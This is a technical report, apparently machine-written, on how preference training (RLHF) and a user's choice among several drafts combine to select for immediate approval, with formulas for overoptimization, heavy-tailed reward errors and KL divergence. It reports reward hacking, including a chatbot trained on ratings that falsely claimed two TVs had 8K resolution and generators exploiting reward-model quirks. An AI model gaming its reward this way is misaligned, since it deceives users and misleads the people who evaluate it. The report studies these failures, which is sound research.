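# When training and live choice select for the same approval: whether the two pressures add, multiply or saturate

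## What are the two selections, and what do both of them select for?

An AI assistant's answer can go through two selections before anyone acts on it. In training, developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, then adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. In use, the assistant may offer several answers to one request, and the user keeps the one she likes best. Both selections favour answers that look good to the reader, which is an imperfect guide to how much they help. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the general hazard, but not what happens when the same measure is the target both in training and in use.

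Suppose a nurse is offered a better-paid job in another city and asks an assistant whether she should take it. The assistant shows her four drafts. One urges her to go and describes the life she might have there, another weighs the salary against the rent, a third focuses on what her partner would do for work, and the last mostly asks her questions. She likes the encouraging draft best and acts on it. A draft's *immediate approval* is how good it seems to her while she reads it, before she knows how the move turns out. Its *true quality* is how good it is for her given full information, including how the following year goes. The encouraging draft may well have the highest true quality too, but she chose it on immediate approval because that was all she could judge. The trained model that wrote the drafts is the *generator*, and her pick among them is a *live selection*.

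### How approval gets into the generator

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then collect human comparisons between outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which output people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

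They collect comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer themselves, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, explain. The standard statistical model, due to Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a hidden score r and lets the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference between two scores:

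P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Answer A wins about 73% of comparisons when its score is one point higher, and about 88% when it is two points higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

If developers maximized only this score, the generator could drift towards outputs unlike anything in the comparison data, where the reward model's predictions deserve little trust. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 measure this movement by *KL divergence*. To compute it, developers sample outputs from the new model, divide each output's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, and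 average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

This trade-off between score and movement has an exact solution. If τ is the price of one nat, the ideal generator is

new probability = old probability × exp(score / τ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This reweighting is an *exponential tilt*. At τ = 1, a draft that scores one point above another becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it, and at τ = 0.5 about 7.4 times. Real training only approximates the tilt. Liu and colleagues also show the equation solved for the score: the logarithm of new over old probability, multiplied by τ, gives the reward model's score back, up to a constant that is the same for all answers to one request. Ideal training therefore leaves the reward model's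 whole ranking inside the generator's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, relies on this identity to train on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model at all. A generator can thus carry a strong selection for approval even where its developers never built a reward model.

This selection is likely to matter for advice. Developers can often use a program to check answers in mathematics and code, and much recent training does so, but Liu and colleagues note that such checks do not capture helpfulness or tone. No program can check whether the nurse should move. The generator learned to give this kind of advice largely from examples and from what raters liked, so all four of her drafts are already agreeable before she reads them.

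### A small search on top of a trained generator

Optimization can take place when a problem comes up, or beforehand. A chess program that searches through possible moves from the current position is a *direct* optimizer. RLHF is *amortized* optimization, because developers do the optimizing once, over a large set of requests, and store the result in the weights. Each new answer then takes one ordinary run of the model. Direct search is limited to the candidates it examines, but it examines them for the case at hand, while an amortized optimizer depends on how well habits formed on earlier requests carry over to a new one. Strong game-playing programs combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, used trained networks to propose promising moves and a search to choose among them. The nurse's situation is similar on a tiny scale, since a trained network proposes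 four drafts and she searches them by reading.

When a scoring program picks the output instead of a person, the procedure is called *best-of-n*. The model generates n outputs, and the program scores each one and keeps the highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also call it rejection sampling or reranking, though Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a training method in which developers fine-tune the model on the selected outputs. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model. A user who presses "regenerate" until an answer suits her is doing something close to best-of-n, one draft at a time.

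How strong is a choice among four? Imagine every draft that the generator might write for the nurse, ranked from 0 (least liked) to 1 (most liked). If ties are negligible, best-of-n makes a draft at rank u exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was. With four drafts, those at the very top become four times as likely, those in the middle half as likely, and those near the bottom all but vanish. The winner stands on average at the 80th percentile. Averaging the logarithms of these factors gives the formula that Gao and colleagues use for the KL divergence of best-of-n:

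KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to 0.64 nats for four drafts and 1.84 for sixteen. Gao and colleagues raised n to 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

Training can select far more strongly than a user choosing from a handful of drafts. By the same calculation, the nurse's choice among four drafts can make an output at most four times as likely as the generator made it, however much she likes it. The exponential tilt from training has no such limit, and with a low enough τ it can multiply the probability of a rare, high-scoring output by thousands.

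But live and training-time selection are the same in kind. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work proved that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning under a KL constraint, and several groups have distilled best-of-n into a model by fine-tuning. One developer may therefore train into the weights a selection that another performs on every request.

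### From true quality to a predicted score

A reward model predicts how much people will approve of a response at the moment they read it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward model as "only a proxy for human preference". That immediate approval is itself a proxy for the response's true quality, meaning what the user ends up with.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this link between approval and true quality. It defines a user's utility as the discounted sum of what she gets from the states and actions that follow the conversation. A rating given at the end of the conversation can reflect only the utility she *expects* given her current beliefs, some of which come from the answer she has just read. An answer can therefore earn a high rating by improving her prospects or just by making her think they are better.

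Liang and colleagues tested the idea in simulated advice settings, including a shop where a customer had to ask a chatbot about products whose specifications she could not see. Her utility was 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if she bought something that missed her requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid. After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when neither did. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. A language model played both customer and rater, so the result shows that approval and utility can diverge under training, but it is little evidence of how often they do so with real people.

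The link between approval and predicted approval breaks in less human ways. Lambert mentions generators that repeat rare tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, because a numerical quirk of the reward model happens to raise the score of such text. One can write the total error as a sum:

score − true quality = (approval − true quality) + (score − approval)

This report calls the part in the first bracket *first-sight error*, which is what people misjudge before they know the consequences, and the part in the second *imitation error*, which is what the reward model gets wrong about people.

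"Selecting on the same proxy twice" can then describe two different arrangements. A developer may use one reward model both as the training signal and as the live judge. Lambert lists both uses, and here first-sight error and imitation error carry over in full, because the reward model overrates the same things when it reranks as it did in training. In the nurse's case the live judge is a person, and the reward model was only an imitation of people like her. She will not approve of a string of rare tokens, so most of the imitation error drops out. If encouragement flatters both her and the raters, first-sight error enters both times. The *shared error* is the part of the error that training and live choice have in common, and its size depends on how closely her judgement resembles that of the raters. A product may also combine the arrangements. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services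 often use techniques related to best-of-n. If such a service reranked many drafts and showed the user the top four, the answer she chose would have been selected for approval three times, in training, in reranking and by her.

Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. Its score is the *gold reward*, and its choices between pairs of outputs supplied the training data for smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gap they measured between a small model's score and the gold reward is imitation error, because the gold model stands in for the rater. The nurse's own pick would count as a correction by that standard, since she would be choosing by the gold reward itself, but it may add more first-sight error when judged by how her year in the new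 city goes.

### Add, multiply or saturate, and in which unit

Suppose training moved the generator towards approval as far as picking the best of 16 drafts from the original model would have, and the nurse then picks the best of four drafts from the trained model. The two selections might add, making them equivalent to picking the best of 20 original drafts. They might multiply, making them equivalent to picking the best of 64. Or they might saturate, because once training has made every draft agreeable, picking the best of four hardly improves on taking the first.

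Whether the two pressures add or multiply depends on the unit of measurement. In the example, the unit is the equivalent number of options. If numbers of options multiply, their logarithms add, and for large n the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1. Two researchers could therefore describe the same result differently, one reporting multiplication in options and the other reporting addition in nats, up to a constant.

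Another drawback of nats is that a nat from training is not equivalent to a nat from the nurse's choices. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect on the gold reward, and they point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the score. They advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization between methods.

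Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another possible unit, and reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike on that scale. Unlike the KL formula, the score also reflects how much approval the nurse gains by choosing, which depends on the standard deviation of her four drafts' scores. If training has made the drafts nearly equal in appeal, she gains almost nothing, yet her choice still counts as 0.64 nats and as one out of four. The gain in score can therefore saturate while selection measured in nats or options stays the same. True quality, by which she will eventually judge the advice, need not follow any of these measures and can fall while all of them rise.

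## How can selecting harder on a proxy lower true quality?

Gao and colleagues gave a generator the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model as the proxy to choose among its answers. The best of ten by proxy score was "A sponge", and the best of a hundred was a tornado. The tornado raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 answers to choose from, the winner was a pothole, which had a higher gold reward than the sponge. But averaged over many questions, the gold reward rises smoothly to a peak and then declines, which is called *overoptimization*, while the proxy score keeps rising.

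### Two curves with a peak

Most later measurements of overoptimization copy the design of this experiment. Gao and colleagues trained the smaller reward models on 90,000 pairs of answers, always labeling the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each small model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They set the generator's average gold reward before any selection to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of gold reward.

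Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. The gold reward R then follows one of two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a governs how steeply the reward climbs and b how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

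The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and has height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and has height b·exp(a/b − 1). Best-of-n has lost its whole gain by d = a/b, at four times the KL divergence of its peak. Reinforcement learning has lost its whole gain by d = exp(a/b), at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

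Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, values invented to illustrate the scale. The gold reward then peaks at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 1,400 drafts, with a gain of 1.25. Choosing among four drafts gains 0.67, more than half of that. Under a curve like this, the nurse with her four drafts is far from the decline, unless an earlier selection has already covered most of the distance to the peak.

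With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and at a greater KL divergence. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gave better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score for a given divergence without raising the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

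Both formulas depend on KL divergence, but it grows too fast in reinforcement learning for a fair comparison with best-of-n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from where the previous one ended, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in that score to reach the same gold reward, and later reached a higher peak. These results therefore don't suggest that training makes worse use of an imperfect score than reranking does, provided that training stops before gold reward starts to fall.

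### Noise that only slows the gain

Why does the curve turn down at all? The obvious suspect is noise. If the score equals quality plus a random error, the top-scoring output probably owes part of its position to luck. Gao and colleagues discuss this under the name regressional Goodhart. This *regressional error* makes quality rise less than the score promises. When quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, then

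average quality at score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Many combinations of quality and error add up to the same score s. Under a normal distribution, extreme values become rare so quickly that one huge error is much less likely than a fairly good output with a fairly lucky error. The likeliest split is in proportion to the variances.

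Suppose both variances are 1, so that on average half of any high score is luck. The best of four then has an average score of 1.46 and an average quality of 0.73. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and quality grows with n, but quality keeps rising too. Gao and colleagues conclude that their declining curves require either a different distribution of noise or a different kind of error.

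Perhaps the trouble is the assumption of independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let quality and error vary together while keeping both normal. With C for their covariance, average quality at the top grows in proportion to the score, with slope

(Var(quality) + C) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2C)

The slope is positive whenever quality varies more than the error does. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be largest for bad outputs, in which case selection lowers quality from the first extra draft. Either way, the slope is the same at every score because jointly normal quantities have a straight-line relation, so correlated normal error can make a proxy useless or harmful but can't make quality rise and then fall.

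Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that, among outputs scoring above a high threshold, the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while average quality keeps increasing. A developer who monitored only that correlation might give up on a score that was still useful.

### Errors with a heavy tail

How a high score is likely to split between quality and error depends on how fast large errors become rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Wealth and financial returns are examples. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely explanation of a huge score is a single huge error, so the score carries hardly any information about quality.

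*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a proxy's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the average without selection as the threshold rises. Average quality can therefore improve under mild selection and lose that improvement under strong selection. If the independent error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

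Exponentially distributed errors are the borderline case, in which stricter selection eventually stops changing average quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) combines such errors with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once an exponential error has exceeded some value, the expected further excess is the same as it was at the start, so beyond a certain threshold, stricter selection leaves average quality unchanged. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for thick-tailed errors is that even if the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.9, keeping less than about the top half may already be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. The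 nurse's favourite of four drafts ranks on average as high as a random pick from the top 40%, so if her misjudgements had such a tail, even choosing the best of four could be too selective.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Suppose a generator shifts probability c/t onto outputs that score above some large t. Its average score rises by roughly c or more, because c/t times t is c. Under a heavy tail, such high-scoring outputs were not extremely rare to begin with, so the KL divergence needed to make them this common shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL penalty, yet be no better in quality than it was before training.

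To test whether reward models have errors of this kind, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two openly available reward models gave to random text, and at the scores that one of them gave to 16,000 outputs of a chat model. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case on random text. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a generator using it 1% of the time would diverge from its original distribution by about 13 nats and gain 0.02 in average score. This is decent evidence that these reward models have light tails, though a stronger search might have found a worse case. It is not evidence about first-sight error, since no people rated anything.

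### Errors that depend on what kind of output it is

If reward models' errors have light tails, independent noise cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, although they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

Selecting harder can lower true quality over part of the range even when the score's errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the mean get a score with normal noise of variance 4, while all better and worse outputs get an exact score. Among outputs that score 2, about 40% really are that good, and average quality is about 0.9. An output that scores 4 is almost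 always a mediocre one with a large positive error, and average quality at that score is only about 0.3. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as the score keeps rising, but it approaches 1, because the best of the noisy outputs need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Quality still stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if this noise were independent of quality.

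Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harsher case, in which the score's errors are heavy-tailed and typically largest for the worst outputs. Strong selection on the score then drives quality down past its starting average, towards its minimum.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to *extremal error*. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, and a relation that holds among those may fail among the unusual answers that strong selection favors. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Something similar could happen to the nurse. Among ordinary drafts, the warmer ones may well be more useful because they take her hopes seriously, but the warmest of a thousand drafts might be warm because it leaves out the rent.

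Fresh labels help with extremal error, because people can compare the unusual answers the generator now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that training runs for k rounds, each with a new reward model, that the distances d add up across rounds, and that a and b stay the same. The final gold reward then increases by b·d·log k. The a term does not change, so regressional error remains however often developers collect new labels.

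### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the *hacking threshold* as the strength of selection beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n one can find it without any assumption about noise. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score from 0 to 1, as with the nurse's drafts, and let q(u) be the average quality at rank u. Treating n as continuous, average quality changes with n at the rate

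∫ q′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

where q′(u) is the slope of quality at rank u. The factor −log u is never negative, so the sign of the result depends on whether quality is rising or falling at the ranks that carry the most weight. As n grows, uⁿ shifts the weight towards the top. If quality rises with rank through most of the range and falls near the top, small n benefits from the rise and large n suffers from the fall. The threshold is the n at which the two cancel.

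Suppose true quality equals rank on the proxy up to the 90th percentile, then falls linearly to zero at the top.

| Options to choose from | Average proxy rank of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The score is perfectly accurate for nine outputs in ten, but true quality is highest when the choice is among four outputs. Choosing among sixteen gives slightly lower true quality than not choosing at all.

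*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also contains a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, average quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. That is too strong, as a counterexample shows. Suppose quality is 1 between the 37th and 82nd percentiles of proxy score and again between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Average quality is then 0.56 for the best of 2, 0.20 for the best of 20, 0.94 for the best of 500 and 0.01 for the best of 50,000. The claim does hold for best-of-n when quality first rises and then falls with proxy rank, the pattern that matters most here. In less regular cases, a developer who finds one peak cannot assume it is the highest.

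The same work tested the idea on small reward models of 44 million parameters. They were trained on labels from a larger reward model, itself trained on human preferences, and in half of the conditions the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels. The small models then ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs gold reward rose and then fell, and the researchers could locate the threshold. A reward model can also disagree with the gold reward from the start, in which case the best policy is not to select at all. To locate the threshold in advance, a developer needs true scores for some outputs, and can then choose n accordingly or hedge by selecting less greedily. Nobody has such scores for how the nurse's next year will go.

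### A ceiling set by the data

A reward model can know only so much about what people prefer, and this limits how much selection is worth doing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a bound on the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The model has a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each response is a sensible answer to a given prompt with probability p. Before selection, the generator's choice is independent of the rewards, so its expected gain is zero. The proof derives one bound on the gain from K and another from M, and uses the smaller.

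To bound the gain through K:

1. Write x for the gold reward of the chosen response minus the overall mean. Under the original generator, x behaves like an ordinary normal variable, and for any t > 0 the average of exp(t·x) is at most exp(t²σ²/2).
2. A standard inequality limits how much a change of distribution can raise an average. For any quantity f, its average under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f).
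3. Setting f = t·x gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t, so one may pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, and the bound becomes σ√(2K).

To bound it through M:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those has an expected gain of zero.
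2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of x among the responses that appear in the comparisons and also suit the prompt, counting the maximum as zero if all of them are below average. On average there are at most 2pM such responses.
3. If Z is this maximum, exp(t·Z) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t·x) over these responses. Its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms gives t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t yields σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

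For a choice among four drafts, K is 0.64 and the bound is 1.13σ. Choosing by true quality would gain 1.03σ, so the bound is close even for small n. The limit from data rises very slowly with more comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, and they recommend letting the KL budget grow in step with log(pM).

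They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. The square root of log M fitted these peaks well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variance when the labels had no noise. The exact formula remains uncertain because plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They approximated reinforcement learning with an exponential tilt over stored answers instead of training a generator, and they used no human preferences.

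The bound limits the gain, but it does not imply that quality falls once K exceeds log(pM). In the part of the proof that constructs a good policy, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons. It gives an average score to responses that nobody has compared, and the responses it selects are, on average, as good as their scores. As selection on this proxy gets harder, the gain levels off but does not decline. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be overconfident about outputs for which it has little evidence, as the small reward model was about the tornado.

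## If both stages rank by exactly the same score, do their effects add, multiply or saturate?

Gao and colleagues measured their curves from a generator not yet optimized for approval. A user of a finished assistant starts further along the curve, because training has already selected for approval. How much further she moves by choosing among drafts depends on how the two selections combine. If both use exactly the same score, we can work out the answer with simple mathematics. A developer who reranks with the reward model used in training comes close to this case.

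### The best of several winners

Suppose training has made the generator reproduce best-of-16, so that each draft it writes is like the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts from the original generator. The nurse sees four such drafts and takes the one with the highest score. This is like splitting 64 original drafts into four groups of sixteen, taking the best draft from each group, and then choosing the best of those four. The chosen draft is also the best of all 64, so the numbers of options multiply.

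The algebra is just as short. Rank the original generator's drafts from 0 to 1, so that a random one has rank u or lower with probability u. The best of m drafts has rank u or lower only if all m do, which has probability u^m. Picking the best of n drafts from the trained generator repeats the same step:

(u^m)^n = u^(mn)

The result holds however the scores are distributed. It also holds when the generator produces the same output more than once, as long as both stages break ties in the same way.

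*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states this rule for stages of equal size, where applying best-of-N to best-of-N gives best-of-N². The version for unequal m and n, the worked numbers and any derivation below without a named source are original to this report.

BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, is training of this kind. It fine-tunes a model so that a single draft follows the best-of-N distribution. Sessa and colleagues reach a large N with less compute by training the model towards the best of two drafts, taking the result as the new starting point and repeating. If each round worked perfectly, ten rounds would amount to best-of-1,024. On a summarization model, they compared repeated rounds of two or four candidates with single-stage training towards best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The single-stage runs levelled off, sooner for smaller N, while the repeated rounds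 kept raising the score. Both approaches gave essentially the same trade-off between score rank and KL divergence. This supports treating nested selections as one larger selection, though all the selection took place in training and an automatic scorer made every choice.

Google DeepMind used a version of BOND to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models. One reason to train selection into the weights is speed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice system that could not use best-of-N live, because a scorer needs complete candidates and the system has to start speaking before its answer is finished. The developers trained the selection into the weights instead. If they later found a way to offer users a choice as well, that choice would apply a second selection on top of the first.

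### What the pick gains after training

Measured by score, the two selections partly saturate. If the original generator's scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-16 training raises the average score by 1.77 of that distribution's standard deviations. Picking the best of four drafts from the original generator would raise it by 1.03. The numbers of options multiply, so doing both is equivalent to picking the best of 64, which raises the average by 2.34. After training, the nurse therefore gains only 0.58 by choosing among four drafts.

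The reason is the *spread*, the standard deviation of the scores among the outputs for one request. The winners of sixteen-draft contests have only a little over half the spread of ordinary drafts. But this narrowing depends on the shape of the distribution. The table compares three shapes, with all gains in standard deviations of the original scores.

| Original distribution of scores | Training alone | Pick alone | Both | What the pick adds after training |
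|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even between two limits | 1.53 | 1.04 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.03 | 2.34 | 0.58 |
| Exponential | 2.38 | 1.08 | 3.74 | 1.36 |

If scores have a hard upper limit, training leaves the pick little room to improve them. If scores follow an exponential distribution, the pick gains more after training than it would have without it, because the best of sixteen exponential values varies more than a single value does. The combined gain in score can then exceed the sum of the two separate gains. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested mostly gave roughly normal scores, so the middle row is probably the best guide when a reward model makes the choice. It is harder to say which row fits a person's sense of how appealing a draft is.

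Asking users only whether choosing had helped would not reveal any saturation. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), the best of n drafts beats a random draft from the same generator with probability n/(n + 1). The nurse's pick from four drafts therefore beats a random draft from the trained generator 80% of the time, the same rate at which her pick from the original generator would beat a random draft from that generator. Against drafts from the original generator, however, a random draft from the trained generator already wins 94% of comparisons, and her choice raises this only to 98.5%.

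### Why the nats more than add

By the formula for best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original generator is 1.84 nats for sixteen options, 0.64 for four and 3.17 for 64. The two selections together therefore cover 0.70 nats more than the sum of their separate divergences. For any m and n, the logarithms cancel and the excess is

(1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n)

which is always less than one nat.

The excess comes from a general identity that also covers other ways of training and choosing. Call the original generator p₀, the trained one p₁ and the distribution of the drafts that users choose p₂. For any draft,

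log(p₂/p₀) = log(p₂/p₁) + log(p₁/p₀)

Now average over the chosen drafts. The left side becomes the KL divergence of the whole process. The first term on the right becomes the divergence of the pick from the trained generator. The last term would be the divergence due to training if one averaged it over all the trained generator's drafts, but here the average covers only the chosen ones. Hence

KL(both) = KL(training) + KL(pick) + cross term

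where the *cross term* is the average of log(p₁/p₀) over chosen drafts minus its average over all the trained generator's drafts. It measures how far the user leans towards the drafts that training had already made more common.

In the nurse's case, log(p₁/p₀) is log 16 + 15·log u. The average of log u is −1/16 over the trained generator's drafts and −1/64 over the chosen ones. Choosing therefore raises the average log-ratio by 15 × (1/16 − 1/64), or 0.70, which is the excess found above.

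The cross term is never negative when training and choice both favour higher scores. It equals the covariance, across the trained generator's drafts, between log(p₁/p₀) and p₂/p₁. For any two drafts, the one with the higher score has at least as large a value of both quantities, so the product of the two differences cannot be negative. The covariance is half the average of such products over random pairs.

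If the nurse instead chose by something unrelated to the score, such as length in a case where length has nothing to do with approval, the cross term would be zero and the divergence would be the plain sum, 2.47 nats. If she distrusted flattery and always took the lowest-scoring of the four drafts, the cross term would be about −1.02 and the total would be 1.46 nats. That is less than the 1.84 from training alone, so her choice would have moved the output part of the way back towards the original generator.

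All these figures assume that the generator rarely writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the score prefers one of them. However large n is, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. After best-of-16 training, this model would give the worse answer once in 65,536 tries. Choosing among four of its outputs would still multiply the number of options to 64, but the four outputs would almost always be the same answer, so the choice would add less than 0.001 nats.

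Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 24δ for four drafts and 8,064δ for 64. A page of advice can be worded in so many ways that δ is normally tiny, so the formula is safe to use for the nurse's drafts. It would not be safe to use for a yes-or-no question.

The answer also depends on the direction in which KL divergence is measured. The usual form averages over the selected outputs, so the outputs that selection has removed barely affect it. *Forward* KL divergence averages over the original generator's outputs, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by n − 1 − log n. When outputs do not repeat, the bound is exact, and forward KL is 12.2 nats for best-of-16, 1.6 for best-of-4 and 58.8 for the two together,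 more than four times the sum. The combination therefore suppresses the less agreeable drafts much more than either selection does alone.

### When training is an exponential tilt

RLHF aims at an exponential tilt rather than at best-of-m, and this changes how much is left for the user to gain. Suppose the original scores are normal with mean 0 and spread s. Their density is proportional to exp(−r²/2s²), and training multiplies it by exp(r/τ). Completing the square gives

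exp(−r²/2s²) · exp(r/τ) = constant × exp(−(r − s²/τ)²/2s²)

An ideal tilt of normal scores gives another normal curve with the same spread s, shifted upwards by s²/τ. The drafts become more agreeable on average but no more alike, although real training may well narrow the spread. The nurse still gains 1.03 standard deviations by choosing among four drafts, however far training has shifted the average, so in this case the two effects add.

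The KL divergences do not add. If training shifts the average score by three standard deviations, the trained generator is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats from the original. The user's pick from four outputs is still 0.64 nats from the trained generator, but its divergence from the original also includes a cross term. For a tilt, log(p₁/p₀) equals the score divided by τ, minus a constant, so the cross term is the user's gain in score divided by τ. With s = 1 and τ = 1/3, this is 1.03 × 3 = 3.09 nats, which brings the total to 8.22. The choice among four therefore adds 3.72 nats to the divergence from the original generator, almost six times what it would add without training. A lemma in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the same relation between score and divergence for tilts in general.

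Multiplying the numbers of options understates the combined effect here. Matching the trained generator's average score by best-of-n alone would take about 440 original drafts, and matching the average after the nurse picks from four would take about 21,000. Her choice therefore multiplies the equivalent number of original drafts by nearly fifty. If training had instead reproduced best-of-440, her choice would have multiplied that number by exactly four.

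This difference is compatible with proofs that best-of-n and the tilt are asymptotically equivalent. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by output length, shrinks to zero as outputs grow longer and n grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the proof to a broader class of models. In the simplest case, where each token contributes independently to the score, the spread after a tilt grows with the square root of the length, while the spread after best-of-n stays roughly constant. Dividing by length hides that difference, but it matters to a user because she can gain from choosing only if the drafts in front of her vary.

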